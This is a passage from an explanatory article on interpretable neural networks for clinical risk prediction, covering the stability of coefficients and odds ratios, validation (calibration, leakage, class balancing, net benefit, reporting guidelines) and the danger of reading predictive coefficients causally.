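For additive networks, Siems and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the average absolute correlation between the outputs of each pair of curves, multiplied by a number that sets its strength. In their simulations, a moderate penalty removed nearly all of this correlation and reduced accuracy only slightly.

When two predictors were identical, the penalized model arbitrarily used one and ignored the other. When the predictors had a correlation of 0.9 and only one affected the outcome, the model usually found the right one. So the penalty can help when the data contain some information about the separate effects, but it also selects a single predictor when they contain none.

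Zhang and colleagues found a case in which the model was hard to interpret even with the penalty. The outcome was $\min(x_1, x_2) - 0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2$, and the two predictors had a correlation of 0.9. As the penalty grew, the correlation between the curves fell, but the curves remained nonlinearly dependent, and neither showed what its predictor contributed. This is a hard test because an additive model cannot represent the minimum of two predictors. But someone modeling real data would not know that the outcome had this form, and the low correlation would look reassuring. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalties that also detect nonlinear dependence.

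### Intervals for coefficients and curves

Standard regression formulas give reliable intervals only for small networks. In *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks*, McInerney and Burke (2026) simulated networks with six predictors and one hidden layer, and tested for an effect of a predictor that had none. A correct test should give a false positive 5% of the time, and the rate was about that when the useful predictors outnumbered the hidden units. With three useful predictors and six hidden units, it was 49% for 500 observations and 30% for 2,000. McInerney and Burke recommend a hidden layer no larger than the input layer. INNER's first layer is many times larger than its input layer, so these formulas can't be relied on for INNER.

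A Bayesian neural additive model, such as the one in *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (2023), estimates a range of plausible weights around the fitted ones and uses that range to draw a band around each curve. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model's approximation treats errors in the separate small networks as unrelated. When predictors are correlated, an error in one curve often offsets an error in another, so the bands may be too narrow where concurvity is worst. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) widens such bands by adding the variation between several trained networks.

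The bootstrap needs fewer assumptions. The builder draws a new sample of the same size from the training patients, with replacement, refits the model and records the odds ratio. After a few hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the odds ratios form an approximate 95% interval. If some copies of a patient are used to fit the model and others are used to decide when to stop training, the check for overfitting will be too optimistic, so all copies should go into the same set. The bootstrap cannot correct an error that every refit shares. For example, if a penalty pulls all the odds ratios towards 1, the interval will be too close to 1 as well.

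### Averaging networks without losing the odds ratio

Because training starts from random weights, developers often train several networks and average their predictions. Most average the probabilities, but Kook and colleagues show that the combined model then no longer yields odds ratios. They average on the log-odds scale instead and call the result a transformation ensemble.

Suppose each of $M$ semi-structured models has the form $a_m + \beta_m x + \eta_m(\text{image})$ on the log-odds scale. Their average is

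$$\bar a + \bar\beta x + \bar\eta(\text{image})$$

This model is of the same kind, and $e^{\bar\beta}$ is its odds ratio for $x$. Similarly, averaging additive networks averages their curves, and averaging INNER models averages each patient's intercept and slope.

Two models can both give a risk factor an odds ratio of 3 but disagree about a patient's baseline risk, for example 5% in one and 50% in the other. Averaging their probabilities gives this patient an odds ratio of 2.1, for the same reason that the odds ratio shrinks in a population that mixes low-risk and high-risk patients. The odds ratio would stay at 3 for a patient on whom the models agree, so the ensemble has no single odds ratio to report. Averaging the log-odds instead keeps the odds ratio at 3 for every patient, and gives this one a risk of 18.7% without the risk factor and 40.8% with it.

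This loses little accuracy. Kook and colleagues prove that the transformation ensemble's log-loss, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the cross-entropy, is never worse than its members' average log-loss. In their experiments, including one on skin lesions from 33,058 patients, the transformation ensemble predicted about as well as an ensemble that averages probabilities.

However, an average can hide differences between the networks. If half the networks give all the weight to blood test A and half give it all to blood test B, the ensemble's odds ratio is 1.49 for each. This value reflects only how often training ended at each solution, even though it looks like a stable finding. Each network's coefficients should appear beside the average.

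Kook and colleagues call the spread of those coefficients algorithmic uncertainty, not sampling error, because every member of the ensemble learns from the same patients. For example, Sidebotham and Jones's logistic regression gave an odds ratio of 1.42 for kidney disease, with a 95% confidence interval that included 1. Logistic regression normally has a single best solution, so refitting the model from a hundred random starts would give 1.42 every time. The spread would be zero, but the confidence interval would be as wide as before. Similarly, adding more networks to an ensemble makes the average more repeatable but does not reduce sampling error, because it adds no patients.

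### A test protocol

The numbers below are starting points, and a builder with a slow network may have to reduce them.

1. **Fix the comparison.** Choose clinically meaningful values, such as age 80 against age 60, and record the odds ratio between them. Apply the same centring, purification or orthogonalization to every fit.
2. **Change only the random start.** Train 20 networks on the same patients. Set aside any that predict clearly worse than the rest, since failed training says little about the data.
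3. **Change the patients.** Refit on 200 bootstrap samples. If the hospital will use an ensemble of five networks, each refit has to train all five. Kook and colleagues found this too expensive to check how often such intervals contain the true value.
4. **Change the method.** Fit a logistic regression with splines to the same predictors. Networks of one design can share a habit that no number of refits will expose, like the drop at 175 mmHg in the tree-based curves.
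5. **Plot the curves over the data.** Draw all the refitted curves on one graph, with a histogram of the patients underneath. Disagreement where there are few patients is expected. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) suggests that if two methods disagree where data are dense, at least one has not finished training, though strongly correlated predictors can also be responsible.

Comparing steps 2 and 3 helps to find the cause:

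| Spread across random starts | Spread across resamples | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | The data determine the odds ratio well, given this design | Publish it with the bootstrap interval |
| Small | Large | Too few informative patients | Publish the wide interval, or collect more data |
| Large | Large | Concurvity, a movable interaction, or a network that absorbs the coefficient | Change the model and repeat the test |

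The same check is worth applying to interactions. Kuskova (2026) studied networks for time series in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* and concluded that instability across independent fits is characteristic of interactions that the data cannot identify.

If the odds ratio is above 1 in some refits and below 1 in others, the builder should normally withhold it. Each extra refit is another chance for the ratio to cross 1, so the builder should set a tolerance in advance. Allowing up to 2.5% of the bootstrap refits to fall on the other side of 1 corresponds to requiring a 95% interval that excludes 1. Under this rule, the builder would withhold the odds ratio of 1.42 for kidney disease. If the odds ratio stays very close to 1 across refits, say between 0.97 and 1.03, the builder can instead report little or no association.

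A predictor can stay in the model when its coefficient is withheld, because it may still improve the predictions. Often a more reliable estimate can be published instead. For the two blood tests, neither separate odds ratio is worth publishing, but in every model the odds of death multiply by 2.23 when both tests rise together.

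## Validating the predicted risks before clinical use

A coefficient can stay the same across refits while the model's predicted risks are wrong, so the risks need separate checks. Most of these checks are the same for an interpretable network as for any other risk model. Their order matters because an early mistake, such as testing the model on patients whose data were used to train it, makes every later result unreliable.

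### The decision and the moment of prediction

The first step is to write down who will use the predicted risk, for which decision, and when. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for prediction models, recommends describing the intended users and the model's place in the patient's care.

A model may use only predictors that are known when the prediction is made. Lee and colleagues' mortality network uses the average diastolic pressure over the last ten minutes of monitoring, so it could help decide where a patient should recover but not whether to operate.

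The risk threshold for acting also depends on the decision. If doctors refer women with an ovarian tumour to a cancer surgeon when the risk of malignancy is at least 10%, they accept up to nine unnecessary referrals for each woman who has cancer. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, argue that such thresholds should come from clinical considerations. A default of 50% would mean that an unnecessary referral is as bad as a missed cancer.

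### Sample size

According to van den Goorbergh and colleagues, the number of patients needed to develop a model depends mainly on the share who have the event, the number of parameters and the expected performance. Counting parameters works for a regression but is a poor guide to the sample size needed for a network with tens of thousands of weights, because penalties and early stopping limit how freely those weights can fit the data.

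A builder can instead train the network on increasingly large portions of the data and see whether performance levels off. In Sun and colleagues' simulations with 18 characteristics, INNER's C-statistic was still rising, from 0.86 with 10,000 patients to 0.92 with 20,000. In real data, that pattern would mean that more patients would probably still help.

The test data also need enough events. Lee and colleagues' test set had 87 deaths. If a perfectly calibrated model predicted 87 deaths, the observed number could easily fall anywhere from about 69 to 105 by chance. With so few deaths, it is hard to distinguish a well-calibrated model from one whose risks are 20% too high.

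### Leakage

Leakage happens when information from the development of a model slips into its evaluation, usually making the model look better than it is. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models for sepsis after abdominal surgery, lists several forms to check for:

- A predictor contains information from after the moment of prediction. Total length of stay, for example, has no place in a model for use at admission.
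- The same patient is in both the training and the test data. One dataset that Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) used in *Tipping the Balance* has 27,829 weeks of glucose readings from only 205 people. A random split of the weeks would put almost everyone on both sides, so the builder should split by person.
- The builder selects predictors or fills in missing values using all the patients, and only then sets some aside for testing.
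- The builder chooses the network's design by its test results. Sun and colleagues appear to have chosen INNER's layout this way, though the layout made little difference.

The same problem occurs if the builder duplicates the records of patients who had the event and then splits the data, because copies of one patient can end up on both sides of the split.

### Internal validation

A model's performance on the patients who trained it, known as apparent performance, is usually too good. Internal validation estimates how well the model would do on new patients from the same population. The bootstrap does this by measuring how much a model's performance drops outside its own training sample:

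1. Develop the model on all the patients and record its C-statistic on them, say 0.84.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample and repeat every development step on it.
3. Take the new model's C-statistic on the bootstrap sample and subtract its C-statistic on the original patients. The difference is the optimism.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times and subtract the average optimism, say 0.04, from the first figure. The corrected C-statistic is 0.80.

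Estimating optimism requires repeating every development step, including selecting predictors, tuning the network and deciding when to stop training. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging the quality of prediction models, includes a question about this. A developer who selects the predictors once, on all the patients, and repeats only the final fit will underestimate the optimism.

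The bootstrap refits that test a coefficient's stability can also be used to estimate optimism. But a bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original patients, so a network that nearly memorizes its training data will still do well on the original patients, and the bootstrap will underestimate the optimism. Cross-validation avoids this problem. In the ten-fold version, the builder divides the patients into ten groups, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until each group has been the test group once. This takes only ten fits, so it is more practical for a large network.

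A single random split is also internal validation, though a less efficient kind. External validation requires patients from another place, period or group. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of models for gallbladder surgery, points out that some researchers use the term for a random split of data from one source.

### Calibration intercept, slope and curve

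Let $L$ be the log-odds that the model predicts for a patient. To check calibration, the analyst fits three small models to the test patients' actual outcomes:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + L \qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = a' + bL \qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = f(L)$$

The calibration intercept $a$ should ideally be 0. A negative value means the predicted risks are too high on average. If $a = -0.5$, multiplying the predicted odds by $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$ corrects this.

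The calibration slope is $b$, and its ideal value is 1. A lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. In internal validation, this is a sign of overfitting. In a readable model, $L$ is a sum of log-odds terms, so correcting a slope of 0.8 multiplies every log odds ratio by 0.8. An odds ratio of 2, for example, becomes $2^{0.8} = 1.74$.

The third model replaces the straight line with a smooth curve $f$. Plotting the risks it estimates against the predicted risks can reveal errors that the intercept and slope don't show, such as predictions that are accurate on average but too low around the treatment threshold.

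A single summary score can't replace these checks. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. Andersen and colleagues' random forest for low blood glucose in intensive care had a low Brier score of 0.016, but only 1.85% of the measurements were low, so predicting a risk of 1.85% every time would score 0.018. The model's calibration slope was 0.11, which means its predictions were far too extreme. *Discordance between reported discrimination and translational-readiness evidence in AI-based ASCVD prediction*, an audit of cardiovascular models, counts neither a Brier score alone nor a Hosmer–Lemeshow test alone as evidence of calibration. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test gives a P value for miscalibration but not its direction or size.

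### What balancing the classes does

When an event is rare, some developers change the training data so that half the patients have it. They may discard patients without the event (undersampling), duplicate patients with it (oversampling), or create artificial patients by interpolating between real ones (SMOTE). They often worry that if 1% of patients have the event, a model can be 99% accurate by calling everyone low risk. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue that this is a flaw in accuracy as a measure and no reason to alter the data.

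The effect on the predicted risks follows from a short calculation. Suppose the builder keeps each patient who has the event with probability $s_1$ and each patient who doesn't with probability $s_0$, whatever their predictors $x$. In the new data,

$$\text{odds}_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{P(Y=1\mid x)\,s_1}{P(Y=0\mid x)\,s_0} = \text{odds}(x)\times\frac{s_1}{s_0}$$

In the opioid data, 23% of patients used opioids. Balancing users and non-users requires $s_1/s_0 = 0.77/0.23 = 3.35$, which multiplies every patient's odds by 3.35 and so adds $\ln 3.35 = 1.21$ to their log-odds. Baseline odds of 0.12 (an 11% risk) would appear as 0.40 (29%). The factor of 3.35 cancels when one patient's odds are divided by another's. In INNER, the intercept $a(Z)$ rises by 1.21, while the slope $b(Z)$ and the odds ratio for pain stay the same.

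If $\pi$ is the original share of patients with the event and $r$ is the share after resampling, the correction is

$$\text{corrected log-odds} = \text{predicted log-odds} - \ln\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\right)$$

Andersen and colleagues trained models on ten clinical datasets, with and without balancing, and tested them on patients in the original class proportions. If this formula holds, the calibration intercept of a balanced model in their results should be $-\ln\big((1-\pi)/\pi\big)$.

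| Outcome | Model | Share with outcome | Intercept from the formula | After oversampling | After undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | Logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.08 | −2.12 |
| Self-reported diabetes | Neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.71 | −1.83 |
| Raised ketones | Logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −1.32 | −1.38 |
| Survival with sepsis | Gradient boosting | 92.6% | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.54 |
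| Death within 48 hours | Gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.91 | −3.16 |

The agreement is close except in the last row, where oversampling shifted the predictions much less than expected. This is probably because the boosted trees fitted the duplicated patients individually, so the extra weight did not spread to similar patients who survived. Subtracting 3.03 from that model's log-odds would make its predicted risks far too low.

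Estimating the correction is therefore safer than assuming it. The builder can fit the first calibration equation to patients in the original mix, preferably ones not used to train the network, and add the resulting $a$ to every prediction. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations with logistic regression, refitting the intercept this way brought the median calibration intercept to within 0.07 of zero. The correction may be less complete for other methods. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard recalibration did not fully correct machine-learning models after balancing.

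The formula can also reveal unreported balancing. Andersen and colleagues' supposedly unbalanced model for cardiovascular death had a calibration intercept of −3.30 and a Brier score of 0.201, although only about 3% of the patients died. Balancing would produce roughly these values, so the model had probably already undergone some reweighting.

Balancing the classes preserves odds ratios only in principle. Undersampling discards patients, which makes every estimate less certain. In one simulated scenario, it left about 25 patients with the event and 25 without to estimate 24 coefficients, and ordinary logistic regression often failed to converge. SMOTE adds synthetic patients, so the factor $s_1/s_0$ may differ between patients. In Andersen and colleagues' data on undiagnosed diabetes, SMOTE reduced one model's calibration slope from 0.98 to 0.17 and its C-statistic from 0.84 to 0.73.

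Balancing also has little benefit. Across the ten datasets, it typically lowered the C-statistic by 0.002 to 0.01. It raises sensitivity (the share of patients with the event whom the model flags), but so does lowering the threshold. A 50% threshold in the balanced opioid data corresponds to odds of 1/3.35 = 0.30 in the original data, or a risk of 23%. Sun and colleagues tried both approaches, and the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the event whom the model leaves unflagged) was 0.71 either way. It is simplest to leave the data unbalanced and choose a suitable threshold.

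### Net benefit

Calibration matters to patients because it affects who gets treated. Net benefit measures this at a chosen risk threshold $t$:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP - FP\times\dfrac{t}{1-t}}{N}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of patients above the threshold who have the event, $FP$ is the number above it who don't, and $N$ is the total number of patients. The fraction $t/(1-t)$ is the harm of one unnecessary treatment relative to the benefit of one necessary treatment. At a threshold of 10%, it is 1/9.

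Suppose a clinic offers a medication review to every surgical patient whose predicted risk of opioid use is at least 23%. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients, 230 of whom use opioids, calculated from the sensitivity and specificity that Sun and colleagues report at that threshold.

| Strategy | Users reviewed | Non-users reviewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
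| Review everybody | 230 | 770 | 0 |
| INNER, original mix | 156 | 200 | 0.096 |
| INNER, balanced and uncorrected | 219 | 585 | 0.044 |

For INNER trained on the original mix, the net benefit is $(156 - 200\times 0.23/0.77)/1000 = 0.096$, equivalent to finding 96 users per 1,000 patients with no unnecessary reviews. The balanced version has the same C-statistic of 0.78 but less than half the net benefit, because it overestimates risk and flags three-quarters of the non-users for review.

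Reviewing everybody has a net benefit of zero here only because Sun and colleagues set the threshold to match the share of users, 23%. A clinic should instead choose its threshold by weighing a missed user against a wasted appointment. Clinicians will disagree about that balance, so analysts usually plot net benefit across the thresholds they consider reasonable. This plot, called a decision curve, also shows the net benefit of treating everybody and of treating nobody. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' ovarian cancer example, the balanced models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% and above, so referring nobody would have been better than using them.

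The formula is based on the assumption that treatment helps patients who have the event. If it doesn't, even a well-calibrated model can cause harm.

### A fair comparison with logistic regression

A network's results mean little without a baseline, and logistic regression with only straight lines is too weak a baseline. The network may predict better merely by learning curves that splines could also represent. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues modelled age and tumour diameter using splines with three knots, which need only two coefficients per predictor. If the network still predicts better than such a regression, it has learned something beyond simple curves, perhaps an interaction.

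For a fair comparison, the regression should use the same predictors, patients and test splits as the network. It should also include any interactions that clinicians already suspect, and the analyst should fit it with standard software.

Sun and colleagues' comparison falls short of this. In their simulations, the logistic regression was a one-layer version of INNER without splines. In the opioid data, the logistic regression's low C-statistic suggested a fitting problem. Balancing the training patients also raised its C-statistic, although balancing should barely change how the model ranks patients. With the original mix of patients, the standard error of its C-statistic over 100 random splits was about 16 times as large as INNER's.

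Systematic comparisons have generally found little difference between machine learning and conventional methods such as logistic regression. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues, which found that machine learning performed no better than logistic regression in clinical prediction. *Performance of Machine Learning Models for Prognosis Prediction*, a more recent review on oral cancer, found that few studies had compared machine learning with conventional methods, and that those studies generally showed comparable performance.

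The 2019 review predates today's tabular foundation models, which are trained on very large numbers of tables before predicting outcomes in a new one. Andersen and colleagues tested one of these, TabPFN, on 1,768 ketone measurements from people with type 1 diabetes. It had a C-statistic of 0.78 and a Brier score of 0.140, compared with 0.76 and 0.144 for logistic regression. The researchers designed the study to test balancing and give no interval for these differences, so this is weak evidence that TabPFN has a small advantage.

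A foundation model is a useful second baseline, although results from one dataset aren't conclusive. If the foundation model clearly outperforms both the regression and the interpretable network, the interpretable network is probably missing something that its builder could add.

### Why predictions and coefficients need separate checks

A model can pass all these checks and still have individual coefficients that are not trustworthy. For example, the three models for two identical blood tests give different odds ratios for each test but predict the same risk for every patient. They therefore have the same C-statistic, calibration curve and net benefit, so validating them on similar patients could not show which odds ratio is right.

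A model with plausible coefficients can still make poor predictions. Andersen and colleagues' logistic regression for coronary disease had a C-statistic of 0.76 with or without oversampling. The oversampled version had a calibration slope of 0.98, so its odds ratios were, as a group, about the right size and would have looked plausible to a cardiologist. But its intercept was off by 2.08, so a patient with a true risk of 11% would get a prediction of about 50%.

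### What the guidelines ask for and what studies leave out

TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI cover regression as well as machine learning. TRIPOD+AI is a list of 27 items that authors should report, and Collins and colleagues stress that it does not measure quality. PROBAST+AI is for judging quality, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it.

| Step | What authors should report (TRIPOD+AI) | What an assessor should judge (PROBAST+AI) |
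|---|---|---|
| Decision and timing | Intended users and purpose, the outcome and its time horizon | Whether the predictors are available when clinicians will use the model |
| Sample size | How the authors arrived at it and why it is sufficient | Whether there is evidence that it was reasonable |
| Internal validation | How they divided the data, all model-building steps and the validation method | Whether they avoided leakage and repeated every step when resampling |
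| Balancing | Why and how they did it, and any recalibration | Whether they recalibrated the model and tested it on unbalanced data |
| Performance | All measures used, with confidence intervals for the results | Whether the measures were appropriate, such as calibration, discrimination and net benefit |
| The model | A formula, code or software that gives predictions for new patients | No question |

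None of the 34 PROBAST+AI questions is about the stability of coefficients. TRIPOD+AI comes closer, with an item on how authors handled differences in parameter values between hospitals or countries. An interpretable network could satisfy both guidelines and still have arbitrary odds ratios, so the refitting tests are also needed.

Recent reviews suggest that many published models fall well short of the guidelines. Studies often omit calibration. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* covers 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care, of which 64 reported a C-statistic, but only 38 reported calibration and 37 assessed clinical utility. Calibration checks can also be incomplete. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* examined seven models for an infection related to dialysis and found no calibration slope or intercept for any of them.

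Sample size and balancing also get little attention. Only 17.5% of the studies in *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* reported a sample size calculation. In *Application Value of Radiomics-Based Machine Learning for Preoperative Risk Stratification*, reviewers applied PROBAST+AI to bladder cancer imaging studies and, for 21 of them, could not tell whether the researchers had recalibrated their models after any balancing.

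Papers often leave out the model itself. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* reports that 83% of the models it reviewed were not available in a form that allows predictions for new patients. This omission defeats the purpose of a readable network, because readers cannot calculate anyone's risk from a list of odds ratios without the intercept, and a printed curve is hard to use without the values it plots.

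Machine-learning studies may report less information than regression studies. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that machine-learning studies followed 28% of the TRIPOD+AI checklist on average, while regression studies followed 38% of the original TRIPOD checklist. However, the comparison used a different checklist for each group, and TRIPOD+AI appeared in 2024, probably after many of the COVID-19 models.

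Developers may also have made checks that they did not report. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of PROBAST because its reviewers expected a full PROBAST+AI rating to reflect mostly missing information rather than demonstrated bias. A hospital considering such a model can ask its developers for the calibration curve. If they never drew one, the hospital will need outcomes from its own patients to draw it.

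## Testing a causal reading of a coefficient

Validation shows whether predicted risks are accurate for patients who get the usual care, but not what would happen if that care changed. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project that compared machine-learning methods for predicting deaths from pneumonia. Hospitals were to admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One method produced simple rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

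Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The lower death rate was real, but a hospital that sent asthma patients home because of it would have removed the care that produced it.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with a C-statistic of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Even so, the researchers decided not to use them on patients. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern as a negative coefficient that anyone could see. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, and they could not tell what else the networks had learned.

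When Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients, asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and the researchers suspect the same cause. Risk was also lower for patients with no recorded blood urea test. Skipping the test doesn't protect patients, and their risk was probably lower because doctors don't order the test for people who look well.

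### The asthma case in numbers

The figures in this table are invented.

| Patients | Risk of death | Odds | Odds ratio against no asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No asthma, usual care | 10% | 0.111 | 1 |
| Asthma, usual care | 20% | 0.250 | 2.25 |
| Asthma, intensive care | 5% | 0.053 | 0.47 |

If every asthma patient in the training data went to intensive care, the data contain nobody from the middle row, and the model's odds ratio for asthma is 0.47. Its predicted risk of 5% is correct for patients who get the same care, so the model would pass a calibration check at that hospital. If only two-thirds of asthma patients went to intensive care, their average risk would be 10% and the odds ratio would be 1. The coefficient therefore depends on how often the hospital sends asthma patients to intensive care, as well as on the disease.

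If the two groups are otherwise alike, the 0.47 is the causal effect of having asthma in a hospital that gives asthma patients intensive care. The 2.25 is the effect of asthma when care stays the same. But a doctor deciding where to treat an asthma patient needs to compare 20% under usual care with 5% under intensive care, which is an odds ratio of 4.75 that no coefficient for asthma gives.

Lee and colleagues' mortality network can be misread in a similar way. An arterial line raises the predicted risk, but anaesthetists tend to place these lines in patients they are already worried about. Leaving the line out would not make such a patient safer.

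### Confounders, mediators and colliders

To find out which coefficients have a causal meaning, researchers draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2020) draw one in *Reflection on modern methods* to ask how much chemotherapy raises a cancer patient's risk of a blood clot.

Tumour size is a confounder in this diagram, because it influences both the decision to give chemotherapy and the risk of a clot. If the model omits tumour size, the coefficient for chemotherapy will include some of the risk caused by large tumours. Platelet count is a mediator, a step on the path from chemotherapy to clots. Adjusting for it means comparing patients with the same platelet count, which removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure.

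A collider is a common effect of two other variables. Suppose patients enter hospital because of either chemotherapy side effects or a clot. Inpatients who have not had chemotherapy are then more likely to have a clot, because side effects cannot explain their admission. Adjusting for hospital admission, or studying only inpatients, would make chemotherapy look protective.

Prediction doesn't require these distinctions. Arnold and colleagues use the example of a clot model for which an algorithm selected two of twenty candidate predictors, tumour site and D-dimer level. D-dimer is a protein that appears in the blood once clotting has begun. It therefore helps predict clots, but removing it from the blood would not prevent them.

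### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often list the adjusted odds ratios for all their predictors in the second table. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) warn against reading them all as the same kind of effect. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the ten-year risk of stroke:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{HIV} + \beta_2\,\text{smoking} + \beta_3\,\text{age}$$

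In their diagram, age affects smoking, HIV and stroke; smoking affects HIV and stroke; and HIV affects stroke. The total effect of a predictor includes every path from it to the outcome. A direct effect leaves out the paths that run through other predictors in the model.

| Predictor | What its coefficient estimates | If an unmeasured factor affects both smoking and stroke | Model for the total effect, without such a factor |
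|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | The total effect | Still the total effect | HIV, smoking and age |
| Smoking | The direct effect, without the path through HIV | Confounded | Smoking and age |
| Age | The direct effect, without the paths through smoking and HIV | Biased, because smoking is now a collider | Age alone |

Estimating the three total effects takes three models. Smoking has to be in the model for HIV, because it is a confounder there, and has to be out of the model for age, because it is a mediator there. The third column is more worrying, because an unmeasured factor can spoil two coefficients while the third stays correct. Nothing in the fitted model would reveal this. (Westreich and Greenland assume that strokes are rare, so that non-collapsibility does not add a further difference between the models.)

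Readers can easily make the same mistake with a list of odds ratios from an interpretable network, or with a page of its curves. Anyone who publishes either should say which coefficient, if any, the model was designed to estimate as an effect.

### Smoking and deaths from COVID-19

In 2020, many people drew a causal conclusion from a coefficient in *OpenSAFELY* (Williamson, Walker and colleagues, 2020), which followed 17,278,392 adults in England, of whom 10,926 died with COVID-19. The study reported hazard ratios, which compare death rates instead of odds, but hazard ratios and odds ratios are almost equal when deaths are this rare. With all the predictors in the model, current smokers had a lower death rate.

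| Adjusted for | Hazard ratio for current smoking (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| All predictors, including other illnesses | 0.89 (0.82 to 0.97) |
| Age, sex and chronic respiratory disease | 0.98 (0.90 to 1.06) |
| Age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity | 1.07 (0.98 to 1.18) |

Smoking causes chronic respiratory disease, which is therefore a mediator between smoking and death from COVID-19. Van Cauwenberg, De Paepe and Poppe (2023), in *Lost without a cause*, point out that the disease may also be a collider. Air pollution, for example, might cause respiratory disease and also raise the risk of dying from COVID-19. Non-smokers with respiratory disease would then be more likely than smokers with the disease to have breathed polluted air. Because the model compares people with the same disease status, it would underestimate the harm of smoking.

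Williamson and colleagues ran the last two models because they distrusted the first result. They wrote that the fully adjusted ratio could not be interpreted causally, and that their data did not support a protective effect of nicotine. Some readers still took the ratio as evidence of protection. Romo, Barcellini and colleagues (2025) write in *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* that misreading such estimates led to unproductive research on nicotine and possibly to more smoking, although they do not measure either effect.

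The 1.07 may still be biased, since smokers may differ from non-smokers in ways the study did not record. People also tend to quit when they become ill, so some of the sickest smokers are counted as former smokers. A later cohort study, *Association between smoking, e-cigarette use and severe COVID-19*, partly avoided this second problem by using smoking status from five years earlier. On that measure, smokers had a higher risk of dying from COVID-19 but still a lower risk of going to hospital with it.

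### How often researchers make this mistake

In *Prediction or causality*, Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021) checked 180 observational studies from leading journals in six medical fields. Of the 47 that set out to predict an outcome, 14 (30%) interpreted their predictors causally. These studies often highlighted modifiable predictors and suggested changing them. One presented a dementia risk score and reported that a higher body mass index had "some protective effects". Dementia can cause weight loss years before diagnosis, so low weight may be an early sign of the disease.

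Romo and colleagues found a higher rate in cohort studies of drug-resistant tuberculosis published between 2018 and 2023. Of 30 studies with a predictive question or method, 15 interpreted predictors as causes and 19 proposed interventions to change them. The two reviews don't show that the problem is getting worse, because they sampled different kinds of studies. The tuberculosis review covered a narrow topic in any journal, while Ramspek and colleagues sampled top-ranked journals and found no confusion between prediction and causal explanation in 30 studies from general medical journals.

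The wording of these papers contributes to the problem, because "risk factor" can mean either a cause or a predictor. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* (Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo, 2026) recommends writing that a factor "was associated with" an outcome and avoiding "protective factor" unless the study was designed to estimate an effect.

### Why patient-specific odds ratios have the same problem

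Estimating a separate odds ratio for each patient, as INNER does, captures more detail in the same data but does not by itself bring the estimates closer to the causal effect. Suppose that the hospital in the invented example sends asthma patients to intensive care only if they are over 60, and that the risks do not otherwise depend on age. INNER would learn an odds ratio of 2.25 for younger patients and 0.47 for older ones. A clinician could easily conclude that asthma is dangerous in the young and protective in the old, when the odds ratios differ only because of the care.

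In the COVID-19 study, the hazard ratio for high blood pressure varied in this way, falling steadily with age from 3.10 in adults under 40 to 0.73 in those over 80. Williamson and colleagues say the reasons are unclear and suggest looking at frailty, other illnesses and medication. A network with patient-specific coefficients could reproduce this pattern without showing what causes it.

Readers might also give patient-specific odds ratios a second causal reading, that changing a patient's other characteristics would change the odds ratio. Westreich and Greenland analyse this with a model in which the log odds ratio for HIV is $\beta_1 + \beta_4\,\text{smoking} + \beta_5\,\text{age}$, a simple version of INNER's $b(Z)$. Even if the odds ratio for HIV is correct among smokers and among non-smokers, an unmeasured factor could cause the difference between them. A smoker who quits would then keep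 the old odds ratio. Similarly, if INNER gave obese patients a higher odds ratio for pain, it would not follow that losing weight makes a patient less sensitive to pain.

A network's flexibility helps when a confounder such as age has a curved effect, because a straight-line term removes only some of the confounding and a network can remove more. But a network cannot adjust for unrecorded variables or show whether a predictor is a confounder or a mediator. *From algorithms to action* likewise argues that, for treatment decisions, the gap between accuracy and usefulness has causal origins, so larger datasets, more flexible algorithms and prospective validation do not close it.

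### What a causal reading requires

A causal claim needs a named intervention that is specific enough to test, such as taking a particular drug for a year compared with taking no drug. "Lower body mass index" is too vague, because dieting, surgery and cancer all lower it but affect survival very differently.

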